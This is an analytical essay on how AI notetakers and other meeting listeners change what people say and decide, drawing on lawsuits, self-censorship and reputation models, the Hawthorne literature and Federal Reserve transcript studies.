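# How an AI listener in the room changes what people say and decide

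## AI listeners and how their effect on talk can be measured

An AI listener is any AI system that takes in a conversation among people, whether it only records what they say or also analyses it or speaks. The most familiar kind is the AI notetaker, which records a meeting, transcribes it and writes a summary. A similar tool in medicine, the AI scribe, listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note. Other systems grade how a meeting is going, answer questions during it, or advise on what the group should decide.

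People adjust what they say to who is in the room, so they may well adjust to an AI listener too, and groups may decide differently as a result. The effect is hard to measure because an AI listener usually comes with a lasting record, new readers and, in a study, a researcher, any of which could also change what people say.

### One remark and its readers

On 3 February 2025 Marathon Engineering & Environmental Services, a New Jersey employer, dismissed the scientist Lindsay Waninger on a video call, she alleges in a complaint described by The Employer Handbook, an employment-law blog. An administrator had switched on Fireflies.ai, an AI notetaker, and it kept transcribing after Waninger left and the company's people stayed on the call. A manager then allegedly said of the person who might replace her, "[h]opefully a relatively strapping young man". Fireflies later emailed Waninger a link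 to the transcript. She sued for gender discrimination on 12 August 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026). No court had ruled on her allegations when the lawyers wrote.

The manager was talking to a couple of colleagues, and software turned the microphone's audio into text. Clifford Chance calls that text a transcript, while FordHarrison's *Virtual Termination Meetings and AI* (2026) treats it as an AI summary that may not be word for word, so it isn't entirely clear which it was. The difference matters because a summary contains only what the software selected.

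How a transcript is stored determines who can read it. Microsoft's *Teams meeting recording and transcript storage and permissions in OneDrive and SharePoint* gives the rules for one widely sold product. By default, a recording goes to the meeting organiser's online folder, even if the organiser never attended. Invitees from inside the organisation automatically get a link, except in very large meetings, but the organiser has to add outsiders by hand. According to an answer on a Microsoft forum, transcripts are kept for 60 days by default, plus 93 in the recycle bin, though administrators can change that and can search and preserve transcripts for legal proceedings. Deleting a transcript may soon matter less, because Microsoft's *AI-generated meeting memory for knowledge retention* (2026) announces a file, still in development in November 2026, from which its Copilot assistant could answer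 questions about a meeting after the transcript has expired.

A court might also read what an AI listener records. A New Jersey judge may refuse to admit the Fireflies text as evidence, but FordHarrison expects that Marathon would still have to tell the other side that the text exists, and that it could lead to new witnesses.

The software's maker may also be a reader. Michigan Public (2025) reported on a federal lawsuit that accuses Otter.ai, a transcription company, of recording private conversations without permission and training its service on them. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the judge held only that the allegations were plausible enough for the main claims to go forward. Clifford Chance is less careful and writes as though the court has already found that Otter was an eavesdropper.

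A listener can make people guarded only if they know or suspect it is there, which they don't always. Baird Holm describes a complaint against Granola, a notetaker that takes audio straight from one user's computer, so no extra participant appears on the call. If the complaint is accurate, nobody at Marathon was thinking about who might read the notes, so the notetaker changed what a remark on the call led to but not the remark itself.

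### Listeners that record, score, speak or advise

Fireflies listened to and recorded the Marathon call. It gave the participants no output until the call was over, so it could have influenced them only through their expectations about the record.

An AI listener that scores meetings gives people a target. Read AI sells software that rates a meeting's "sentiment" and "engagement" from participants' facial expressions, head movements, tone of voice, choice of words and share of talking time. It combines these into a single score. Scores above 80 count as good and those below 70 as poor, and participants can look up their individual results. In the EU and the UK, the score doesn't use video, and users anywhere can turn the ratings off.

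An AI listener that speaks adds its own words to the conversation as it happens. Microsoft offers an agent called Facilitator that answers questions in the meeting chat, posts the agenda, runs a countdown and ticks off topics as the group starts on them. At present people mostly have to ask it. From February 2027, according to Microsoft's *Facilitator proactively detects and resolves knowledge gaps in meetings* (2026), customers will be able to turn on a feature that spots gaps in what participants know and posts answers from the web unasked. The agent in *Jarvis* (2026) joins a group conversation by voice.

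A listener that decides or advises gives a view on the question the group has met to settle, such as which candidate to hire or whether to approve a loan. The line between this and recording is not sharp, because a tool bought to take notes can also settle, in a small way, what the meeting decided. Evron and Schneier (2025) point out in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* that a notetaker assigns action items and determines which remarks were important, and that people later treat its summary as impartial evidence.

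### Four routes from listener to talk

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech because they fear what a watcher or a record may bring. It reduces candour, which here means saying what one thinks or knows when it may be unwelcome or risky. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), the Atlanta corporate lawyer Justin Daniels says he won't discuss anything substantive until the notetaker is off, since sharing a client's words with a third party might forfeit the legal privilege that protects them. *I, Robot?* (2025) is a researcher's seven-month diary of logging their own messages for a personalised AI communication aid. The researcher began to self-censor during the first two weeks, and once went back to an old notes app to complain about a neighbour so that no record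 would exist.

People perform for the listener when they shape their speech to suit what they believe the AI, or whoever reads its output, rewards. Evron and Schneier expect meeting attendees to start addressing the software more than their colleagues. The longer version of their essay, *AI Summarization Optimization* on Schneier on Security, lists tricks such as repeating key points, timing an intervention well, and using stock phrases that a summariser is likely to pick up. This is a forecast, not a measurement, but it is reasonable for people who already know how to get a point into the minutes.

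Deference means giving the AI's view more weight than its accuracy on the question warrants. For example, Facilitator might post a wrong delivery date in the chat, and the one engineer who knows better might not correct it because the answer looks official. Accepting a correct answer from a reliable system isn't deference. Researchers therefore can't measure deference just by counting how often people agree with the AI.

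Spillover occurs when an AI's words or topics turn up later in conversations between people. For example, an AI summary on Monday might list a complaint about understaffing under "resource alignment", and by Thursday the team might be using that phrase from the summary. This can happen even if no AI is present on Thursday and nobody remembers where the phrase came from.

An AI listener may also help a conversation. A junior employee may speak up more readily when a record will prove that she raised the problem. A listener might also even out who speaks. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026), speaking time was somewhat more balanced when team members used an AI agent called Emily before their meetings than in the control condition. The researchers measured balance with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone talks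 for the same time and approaches one when a single person does all the talking. With only seven groups, the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15).

An AI listener's effects on different people can cancel out. If one person goes quiet and another talks more to get their points into the AI's summary, the total amount of talk can stay the same, and a researcher who measures only the total will report that the AI had no effect.

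### Compared with what?

Any claim about the effect of an AI listener depends on the comparison condition: no listener at all, a human listener, or plain recording. Take some invented numbers. A team raises ten objections in a meeting that nobody records, nine when a colleague takes minutes, seven when a machine records the sound, and six when an AI notetaker is on. Comparing the notetaker with no record gives a loss of four objections, which splits like this:

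(no record − AI notetaker) = (no record − recording) + (recording − AI notetaker)

4 = 3 + 1

Three of the four objections were lost because of the recording, and only one because of the AI. A tape machine from 1975 might also have led to the loss of three. A board that already records its meetings would lose one objection by switching to the notetaker, and a board that relies on a human secretary would lose three. All of these figures are correct, and the headline "AI notetakers suppress dissent" could be based on any of them.

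Many studies can't isolate the effect of having an AI listener. *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025) had each participant take notes with three levels of help: structured notes written by AI about every two minutes, an AI summary after each speaker's turn, and a live AI transcript. This is a sensible way to test whether more help is worse than less, but it can't show how an AI listener compares with none, because even the lowest level of help included one.

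Practitioners' arguments also mix the effects of recording with those of being on camera. Harrison and Macchiarella (2026) warn in *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* that recording may lead people to hold back criticism. The research they describe in most detail is about video calls, including an experiment in which seeing one's own live image made people more self-conscious. These findings about cameras may also apply to recorders, but someone would need to test that.

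Comparing recorded with unrecorded meetings in ordinary offices is a poor way to measure an AI listener's effect, because people choose what to record. An Associated Press article suggests using the notetaker for part of a meeting and switching it off for delicate topics. In a company that follows this advice, the recorded parts will be blander than the unrecorded ones even if the software has never inhibited anyone.

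### Silence, and what people say they would do

The millions of transcripts that AI listeners generate are the easiest data to get on their effects, but on their own they are close to useless for detecting a chilling effect. A transcript records only what people said, so it omits objections that nobody raised, and a meeting where everyone agreed can produce the same text as one where everyone was afraid. Summaries make this worse. Roi Carmel, whose company Spotlight.ai sells meeting software, told Reworked that a summary may log "team aligned on next steps" and leave out the person who disagreed but chose not to fight.

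Researchers can also ask people, but the answers are often stated intentions, meaning what people say they would do rather than what researchers observe them doing. In *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated minutes in automotive engineering, 41 people said whether they would agree to have meetings recorded, on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). The average was 1.59 and the median was 1. The question came with a promise that the recording would be deleted after processing and used for nothing else, which real deployments may not offer. Someone who agrees to be recorded may still avoid saying anything risky during the meeting.

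Such answers also reflect attitudes that have little to do with the system being rated. Participants in the *Jarvis* study who used a voice assistant at least monthly rated their willingness to use the agent at 4.00 on average, compared with 2.78 for those who never used one. Most of the low ratings came from a few people who had used neither voice assistants nor AI in meetings.

People's reports of their own past behaviour are a little better, but they can suggest a much stronger effect than other measures do. In the Emily trial, participants said clearly that the agent had influenced how they took part. Timed measurements changed in the same direction, but the change was too small and the groups too few to confirm this.

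### The observer effect

Being in a study can change behaviour too. Researchers usually call this the Hawthorne effect, after the Western Electric telephone plant near Chicago where experiments began in 1924. In the textbook version, output rose every time engineers changed the lighting, even when they dimmed it, because the workers were responding to the attention.

The original data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments give little support for the Hawthorne effect. Most scholars believed the records had been destroyed until Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Every lighting change had been made on a Monday, and output rose on Mondays whether or not the lighting changed. Levitt and List did find weaker signs of an effect, with output 3 to 4 percent higher while experiments were under way,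 but that difference disappeared when they compared output in the same room within the same month.

Newer studies support a weaker and less consistent effect than the popular account of Hawthorne. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, reviewed 19 studies designed to test for the effect, nearly all in health research, and 12 found a statistically significant effect of some kind. Across the eight that tested being observed or knowing that one was being studied, the odds of the behaviour in question were about 21 percent higher (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 41 percent). The studies varied so much that the reviewers doubted there was a single effect to estimate, and they could not say what causes such effects or when they occur. Researchers studying meetings therefore can't correct their results by subtracting a standard Hawthorne effect.

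Taking part in a study may change people's behavior and hide the effect being measured. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* describes a French trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms, with 10,597 patients. The advertising made no difference, but vaccination rose by about 3 percent in both arms of the trial while coverage across the district fell by 2.4 percent. The researchers suspected that taking part in the trial was the reason. A trial of AI notetakers in meetings could have the same problem. If people are already guarded because a university is studying them, a notetaker may have no further effect, and the trial could miss an effect that would appear in an ordinary office.

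### The experiment one would want

The ideal experiment holds the same meeting under four randomly assigned conditions: no record, human minutes, plain recording, and an AI notetaker. Random assignment stops people from choosing which meetings to record. The four conditions allow the subtraction set out above, and they include human minutes because many committees would be giving those up for an AI notetaker.

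A group can't hold exactly the same meeting twice, because people remember what they said last time. In practice a researcher would give many groups the same task and the same stakes, or take each group through all four conditions in random order. The second design needs fewer groups, but a team that learned caution in its recorded week may stay cautious in the next.

The conditions must also match in everything except the listener. If the AI summary goes to the whole department and the plain recording sits in a locked folder, any difference could come from the larger human audience rather than the AI. Participants should hear the same promises about who will read the record and how long it will be kept. A useful refinement would be to use identical equipment in two conditions and tell only one set of groups that an AI will process the sound, which would separate the effect of believing an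 AI is listening from the effect of the equipment.

A researcher can't tape the no-record condition to see what people say, because taping creates a record. *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, a study of malaria care in Tanzania, describes the same difficulty, that the observer effect is hard to measure without inducing it. Secret taping would avoid the problem, but it would be done without consent and, in some places, illegally. A better method is to privately give each participant a fact beforehand that bears on the decision, including some facts the boss won't welcome. The researcher then checks which facts reached the group's final decision and asks everyone in confidence what they kept back. This works equally well in all four conditions. It also reveals omissions that a transcript wouldn't show, because the researcher knows in advance what there was to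 say.

Finally, the experiment would have to be large. A listener affects a whole group at once, so the sample size is the number of meetings, not the number of people. The Emily trial's estimate of the effect on speaking time was about 0.4 standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting an effect of that size with 80 percent probability takes roughly 100 meetings in each of the four conditions, or 400 in total, if each group meets only once.

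## What theory predicts when speakers know they are recorded

Theorists have explained guarded speech in two main ways. In deterrence models, people hold back because someone may punish them for what they say. In reputation models, people choose their words to look competent, even though nobody will punish them. Theorists developed these models with governments, fund managers and expert committees in mind, so applying them to an AI listener is an inference.

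### Fear of punishment

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, modelled an authority and the people under it. The authority could be a government, an employer or a social media platform. The model has five quantities:

- Desired dissent (d) is how strongly a person would object if objecting cost nothing, from 0 to 1.
- Boldness (b) is how much the person cares about speaking as they wish, relative to avoiding punishment.
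- Surveillance (w) is how closely the authority watches, from 0 to 1.
- Tolerance (t) is the level of dissent up to which the authority punishes nobody, from 0 to 1.
- Severity (s) is how hard it punishes beyond that level.

Each person chooses how much dissent to express, a, which can be anything from 0 to d. The authority notices with this probability:

chance of notice = w + (1 − w) × a

A loud objection therefore attracts attention even where surveillance is weak. The person's payoff is:

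payoff = b × (1 − d + a) − punishment

The first part is largest when people say everything they want to say (a = d). The punishment is zero if the authority doesn't notice the remark or if the remark is within its tolerance, t. Otherwise it is either a fixed amount, s, or proportional to how far the remark exceeds the tolerance, s × (a − t).

Anyone whose desired dissent is within the tolerance speaks fully, because doing so is free. Everyone else has to weigh it up. Under proportional punishment, saying a little more always brings the same gain, b per unit. The expected cost keeps rising, though, because a stronger remark is both likelier to attract notice and more expensive if it does. Gain and cost are equal at this point:

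a* = ½ × [t + (b − w × s) / ((1 − w) × s)]

People express all the dissent they want to if a* is at least that high. If a* is lower than that but above the tolerance, they dissent only up to a*. If a* is at or below the tolerance, they keep their dissent within the tolerance.

Suppose an engineer wants to tell a meeting that a product launch must stop (d = 0.8). Her boldness is 1, the tolerance is 0.1 and the severity is 1.25. A colleague takes rough minutes, so surveillance is 0.2. Then a* is ½ × [0.1 + 0.75 / 1] = 0.425, and she says something like "I have some concerns about the schedule". Her expected payoff is 0.41, compared with 0.27 if she said everything and 0.30 if she stayed within the tolerance. The table shows how much dissent she and two colleagues would express as surveillance rises and nothing else changes.

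| Surveillance | Engineer (d = 0.8, b = 1) | Mild critic (d = 0.25, b = 1) | Bold critic (d = 0.8, b = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The engineer and the mild critic are equally bold. At a surveillance level of 0.6, the mild critic still says everything and the engineer doesn't, but under perfect surveillance they behave alike. The authority then notices every remark, so each extra unit of dissent is sure to bring a gain of b and a loss of s. The strength of a person's disagreement multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so it cancels out, and the choice depends only on whether b is at least as large as s.

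When punishment is proportional, the formula used by Daymude and colleagues predicts that bold people speak more frankly as surveillance rises. They write that self-censorship grows with surveillance, but their formula implies this only for people whose boldness is below the severity of the punishment. Softening a remark gives bolder people a fair chance of escaping notice when surveillance is weak, but no chance once the authority sees everything, so they may as well be blunt. This prediction may be an artefact of how the formula treats being noticed, and it would need testing on real people.

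The result about boldness also does not hold if punishment is flat. Under perfect surveillance, a person then speaks only if b × (d − t) exceeds s. With the tolerance and severity above, someone with a boldness of 2 would speak if their desired dissent were 0.8 (1.4 against 1.25) but not if it were 0.6 (1.0 against 1.25). A company that dismisses anyone who crosses a line will stop hearing moderate objections first, and will still hear from a few bold people who disagree strongly.

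In this model, an authority can always silence everyone by tolerating nothing, seeing everything and threatening a harsh enough penalty. It then punishes nobody, because nobody speaks out. A company that has never disciplined anyone over a transcript may therefore have silenced its employees completely or not at all. The model uses each person's own estimates of surveillance, tolerance and severity of punishment, so a notetaker that people have forgotten, like the one on the Marathon call, deters nobody.

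### Wikipedia readers after June 2013

In June 2013 the press began reporting on mass online surveillance by the US National Security Agency, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. People's estimates of surveillance went up, while the authorities' tolerance and the severity of punishment had not obviously changed. Daymude and colleagues illustrate their model with what happened next on Wikipedia.

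Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined whether people became less willing to read about terrorism after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. He counted monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 English-language Wikipedia articles matching terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Average monthly views fell 19 percent, from 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million after. A regression that separates a sudden drop from the longer trend put the immediate fall at over 30 percent. Views of the article on Hamas distorted the data by spiking during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the immediate fall was just under 25 percent, and the trend changed from about 41,000 more views each month before the revelations to 26,000 fewer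 each month after.

The weak point of Penney's study is its comparison. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 percent in the same month, so the revelations could account for only about ten points of the drop. Penney had no true control group, since online surveillance could affect everyone, and used other articles instead. In one version of the comparison, views of articles about domestic security agencies fell by about 19 percent that June, against 26 percent for the terrorism articles most likely to worry readers. Penney treats the 19 percent fall as no real effect because it wasn't statistically significant, but a significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in the other don't show that the two groups differ. After a correction for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the last, the gap widened to 7 percent against 25. The changed trend is better evidence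 because total Wikipedia traffic kept rising, although fading news interest in terrorism could also produce a slow decline.

Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each of the topics if they knew the government was monitoring. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Penney reads that as a sign of avoidance, but 2.62 is below the midpoint of 3.

Lawyers had doubted chilling effects long before this study. Frederick Schauer, who gave an early classic statement of the theory, conceded in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable", and in 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed such fears as "too speculative". The hardest objection to answer is Daniel Solove's, that nobody can know what people would have said if the government had not been watching. Penney's method partly answers it, because page views before June 2013 suggest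 what readers would have done otherwise.

The study's results match the general direction the model predicts, but they can't test its details because page counts don't show who stopped reading, how bold they were or how strongly they disagreed with anyone. Looking up "dirty bomb" alone at home is also very different from contradicting a manager in a meeting.

### Wanting to look competent

Most people in meetings face no punishment for a remark, but they do care what it suggests about them. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between a boss seeing what an expert did and seeing how it turned out. Its numerical example can be applied to credit analysts. Half of all borrowers fail, and half of all analysts are good. A good analyst spots every borrower who will fail but can only guess about the sound ones, while a bad analyst guesses about all of them. Analysts don't know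 which kind they are.

Suppose analysts judge whether a borrower is sound or will fail. An analyst whose private reading is "will fail" has a 3 in 5 chance of being good, compared with 1 in 3 for one whose reading is "sound", so saying "will fail" makes an analyst look better. If the boss sees only whether each call turned out right, analysts do best by reporting honestly, and they are right 62.5 percent of the time. If the boss also sees the verdicts, an analyst who calls a borrower sound when it goes on to fail must be a bad one, whereas a false alarm carries no penalty. Every analyst then says "will fail", they are right half the time, and the boss learns nothing about which analysts are good.

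This is performing for the listener, and people can do it by speaking up as well as by staying silent. Prat's analysts all speak up and sound alarmed. Prat points out that the US Supreme Court had the same worry in 1974, when it wrote that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". In his model, the easier it is for the boss to see how things turned out, the more safely the boss can also watch what people say. Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, add that even seeing outcomes can backfire when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other.

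*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) models two experts who must decide on a project that looks like a poor bet at the outset. A competent expert judges the project's prospects correctly, while an incompetent one gets only noise, and neither knows whether they are competent. Two competent experts always agree, so an open disagreement proves that at least one of them is incompetent. Both therefore want to present a united front afterwards, even the one who was right.

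The same wish can distort the decision. Suppose each expert has a 50 percent chance of being competent, and they approve the project only when both read it favourably. Outsiders can then infer from an approval that the two agreed, and their estimate that either one is competent rises to 60 percent. After a rejection, which could follow a disagreement, the estimate falls to about 45 percent. The experts are therefore tempted to approve on mixed evidence, and the one who cares more about reputation has a reason to exaggerate the project's merits to the other. Visser and Swank see something similar in the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The CIA officials whose reputations were tied to the plan gave a rosy account of it, and the historian Arthur Schlesinger held back his objections for fear of seeming presumptuous.

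*Markets Assessing Decision Makers and Decision Makers Impressing Markets*, a laboratory experiment by Renes and Visser, found that concern for reputation greatly reduced the useful information available to outsiders, and that the outsiders relied less on committees' statements as a result.

### Committees under observation in Zurich

In the model in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016), committee members privately know their own ability, a feature missing from the models of Prat and of Visser and Swank. Fehrler and Hughes tested their model on 132 students in Zurich. In each of 20 rounds, a coin toss picked a blue or a red jar, and two voters had to identify it while a third student observed. On average, a quarter of voters were well informed and received a ball of the jar's true colour. The rest received a ball drawn from a jar with 11 balls of its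 own colour and 9 of the other, so their ball matched the jar's colour 55 percent of the time. Voters told each other their colour in a straw poll, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. Blue was the status quo, and red needed both votes.

The observer then estimated how likely the voters were to be well informed. The voters' pay depended only on that estimate, not on whether their decision was correct. The researchers varied what the observer could see. The figures are percentages of wrong decisions.

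| What the observer saw | Jar was blue | Jar was red | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Decision and votes | 15.5 | 46.1 | 30.8 |
| Decision, votes and talk | 15.8 | 50.7 | 33.3 |

Observed committees made more mistakes overall. They stuck to the status quo, so they missed half the cases where they should have changed it, but they also made fewer needless changes. An organisation that fears a wrong change much more than a missed one might reasonably prefer to have its committees observed.

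When the observer saw only the decision, 92 percent of voters told their partner in the chat how well informed they were, nearly all truthfully. When the observer could read the chat, about half did. Four in five of those claimed to be well informed, and half of these claims were false, so poorly informed voters no longer knew whom to believe. They also had a reason not to change their minds, because a voter who says blue in the straw poll and then votes red has more or less admitted to guessing. When a partner claimed to be well informed and reported the other colour, poorly informed voters always switched if the observer saw only the decision, but about 47 percent switched if the observer could read the chat.

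Speakers in these conversations stopped saying "I don't really know", and disagreement in the voting went up. A study that counted only objections would have missed this harm.

In the middle condition, where votes were published but the talk stayed private, the theory predicted no harm because partners could still be honest with each other. But well-informed voters misreported their colour 19 percent of the time, apparently to stand out from their partners, and error rates were close to those under full observation. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on real committees, whose members also care about getting the answer right. It used strangers, small sums and a human observer who followed the chat live.

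### Better prepared and less frank

Being watched can also do good. Older economic models of careers, beginning with Bengt Holmström's, predict that people work harder the more their boss sees. Fehrler and Hughes leave that effect out because their model doesn't include effort. *Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018) models committee members who gather information before they deliberate and who care about their reputation for expertise, including among their fellow members, which gives them a reason to prepare.

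Concern for reputation can lead people to come to a meeting better informed, because preparing can only help them make a good impression. It can also keep them from using that information, because disagreeing in the meeting can spoil the impression they make.

Take three committee members who each have a 70 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and whose mistakes are independent. If they vote honestly, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

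0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If all three members vote honestly, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. If even one member echoes the chair, the committee is only as accurate as the chair, at 70 percent, because those two votes make a majority. If each of the other two members echoes the chair on 30 percent of questions, independently of each other, the committee is right 74.1 percent of the time, so about half the benefit of having three people is lost.

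Suppose a recording makes everyone prepare harder, so that each member is right 75 percent of the time. An honest committee's accuracy would rise to 84.4 percent. A committee that echoes its chair would be right only 75 percent of the time, which is worse than an honest committee whose members are each right 70 percent of the time. The echoing committee will look better in the transcript, however, because it agrees on every question, while the honest committee with 70 percent members is unanimous on only 37 percent.

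Independent voting is less valuable when members differ in what they know. If one member of a three-person committee always has the answer and the other two are right 55 percent of the time, the committee is never wrong when it listens to the expert. If the other two stick to their own first opinions, as the students in Zurich tended to, the majority is right about 80 percent of the time.

### What an AI listener changes

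A colleague who takes minutes spends an hour on an hour's meeting and writes perhaps a page, whereas an AI notetaker takes almost no effort to leave on. Notetakers will therefore probably record small meetings that nobody would have minuted, where people may have been frankest. In the deterrence model, surveillance rises from a low level and the engineer moves down her column in the table. The model assumes that the authority uses resources to punish people but none to watch them, which is fairly accurate for software but odd for human listeners. A board that already keeps a full recording would see much less change.

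Making a record searchable matters most for mild remarks. Someone taking minutes will notice an argument but may leave out a muttered doubt, while a search for "safety" finds both. Deterrence theory therefore predicts that some mild critics, who relied on being overlooked, will stop speaking up. For people with a reputation to protect, the bigger risk is being seen to change their minds. In Zurich an observer had to follow the conversation to notice a voter switching sides. With a searchable archive, any reader willing to look can compare what someone said in March with how they voted in May.

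The two families of model have opposite implications for how long a record should be kept. The longer it is kept, the more people can read it, and some of them may be stricter. A cautious speaker would allow for the least tolerant manager likely to read it, and so say less. Prat's argument supports keeping records longer, because a record that survives until the outcome is known shows who was right and makes empty conformity riskier. A transcript deleted after a few months, as Microsoft's default settings allow, may let a manager see who said what but be gone before anyone can tell who was right.

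People are also less sure who will read an AI record than who will read the minutes. In the deterrence model, someone who imagines the worst reader behaves as though that reader existed. In the reputation models, the effect is mixed. An analyst who doesn't know whether the reader admires warnings or optimism can't tell which verdict will sound clever, so there should be less of the performance Prat describes. Visser and Swank's prediction still holds, because disagreement looks bad to any reader who assumes that competent people agree. When it is unclear who will read the record, bland agreement seems more likely than polished performance.

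Speakers may also move their frank talk to private meetings. In *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2009) predict that experts who must publish transcripts will hold pre-meetings out of public view. The paper draws on evidence from the US central bank's rate-setting committee. In Fehrler and Hughes's theory, such private talk would undo the harm of being observed, but their Zurich committees did only slightly better with private talk and public votes than under full observation.

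## A central bank committee and listed companies that learned of a new listener

Members of the committee that sets US interest rates learned in October 1993 that staff had been keeping near-verbatim records of their private meetings. In 2011 listed American companies learned which words investors' software was likely to count against them. Economists could treat both events as natural experiments and compare how people expressed themselves before and after. Some people had more reason to care than others, so economists could also compare how much each group changed, which is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison alone.

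### The tapes at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the US central bank's main interest rate at eight meetings a year. Seven governors in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks take part, but only twelve of these nineteen officials vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help with the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but first they typed out almost everything people had said and kept a copy.

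Most members learned of the transcripts on a conference call on 15 October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be less secretive. Alan Greenspan, the chair, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. It did not formally commit to publishing future ones until February 1995, but members could expect it from November 1993.

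The accident gave economists rare transcripts of people who thought no lasting record existed. The committee taped its meetings both before and after October 1993, but members' beliefs about what would happen to their words changed.

### More numbers, fewer questions

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) analyses the transcripts of 149 meetings under Greenspan, totalling about 5.5 million words. It mainly compares the four years before November 1993 with the four years after, for the 19 members in office that month.

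Each meeting has two main discussions. In the first, members take turns describing the state of the economy, drawing on weeks of preparation, and Greenspan tended to say little. In the second, Greenspan opened with the policy he favoured and the others responded. If publication makes members prepare harder, the effect should appear in the first discussion, while any added pressure to conform should affect the second.

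Hansen and colleagues counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They also tracked what each person talked about using a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The table gives some of the percentage changes. An asterisk marks those statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| | All members, after 1993 | Newcomers relative to veterans, after 1993 | Newcomers relative to veterans, false date of 1990 |
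|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, economic discussion | +53* | +48* | +48 |
| Words, policy discussion | +30* | +17 | +54* |
| Statements, policy discussion | −16* | −34* | −19 |
| Questions, policy discussion | −29* | −52* | −24 |
| Numbers, policy discussion | +45* | +78* | −27 |

The first column suggests that the policy discussion turned from a conversation into a series of speeches, with members speaking less often but at greater length and asking fewer questions. These changes may have had other causes. The Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which could have removed short interjections. The economy also changed, and central bankers everywhere may have become more technical after the economist John Taylor published an influential paper on interest rates in 1993.

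### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Difference-in-differences is a method for removing such influences. It needs one group that the event should affect strongly and another that it should affect weakly:

effect = (change in the strongly affected group) − (change in the weakly affected group)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that newcomers went from 6 statements per meeting to 3.5, while veterans went from 6 to 5.5. The newcomers' change is −2.5 and the veterans' is −0.5, so the estimated effect is the difference, −2. If heavier editing removed half a statement per meeting from everybody, subtracting one change from the other cancels it.

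Hansen and colleagues separated members by how many years they had worked in the Fed system. A newcomer still has a reputation to earn, while outsiders have already formed an opinion of someone with thirty years' service. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St Louis Fed, said that a young, career-minded president with a family to support tends to be "more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

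Their regression does the subtraction across all levels of experience at once. It includes a separate average for each member, so that a naturally talkative person doesn't distort the result, and for each meeting, so that a recession doesn't either. It estimates how much more a year of experience mattered after November 1993 than before. The table's second column shows the result for a newcomer compared with a colleague who had 20 more years in the Fed.

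The subtraction also removes any effect that publication had on everyone equally. If all 19 members had become equally guarded, the estimate would be zero. A difference-in-differences result can therefore show that a listener changed some people more than others, but it can't measure the total effect.

The method assumes that the gap between the groups would not have changed without the event. Hansen and colleagues tested this by pretending that the news had broken in October 1990 and using only meetings from before the real date. If the assumption holds, every figure in the last column should be close to zero. Only one is statistically significant, which satisfied them, but the increase in newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion is as large at the false date as at the real one. The tests at the false date are imprecise, so that increase may be noise, or newcomers may already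 have been turning to numbers faster than veterans.

Other signs of preparation pass this check. After 1993, newcomers' talk about economic data in the first discussion rose by 24 percent relative to veterans', while the estimate at the false date has the opposite sign. Newcomers also brought up subjects that their colleagues were not discussing. In the second discussion, they covered fewer topics and spoke and asked questions less often. People who knew that strangers would read their words seem to have prepared more and then taken less part in the discussion.

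### Did members stop disagreeing?

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the same event to study disagreement. Votes are a poor guide to disagreement because under Greenspan only 7.5 percent of official votes were dissents, although members frequently argued for one policy and voted for another. They therefore looked at what members said in the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 as well as how they voted, and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement after 1993. A 2004 version of the paper reported this both for the interest rate and for the "bias", the committee's signal about its next move.

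This before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as the table's first column. When Hansen and colleagues applied their difference-in-differences analysis to Meade and Stasavage's record of dissent, the result pointed towards less dissent by newcomers but wasn't statistically significant.

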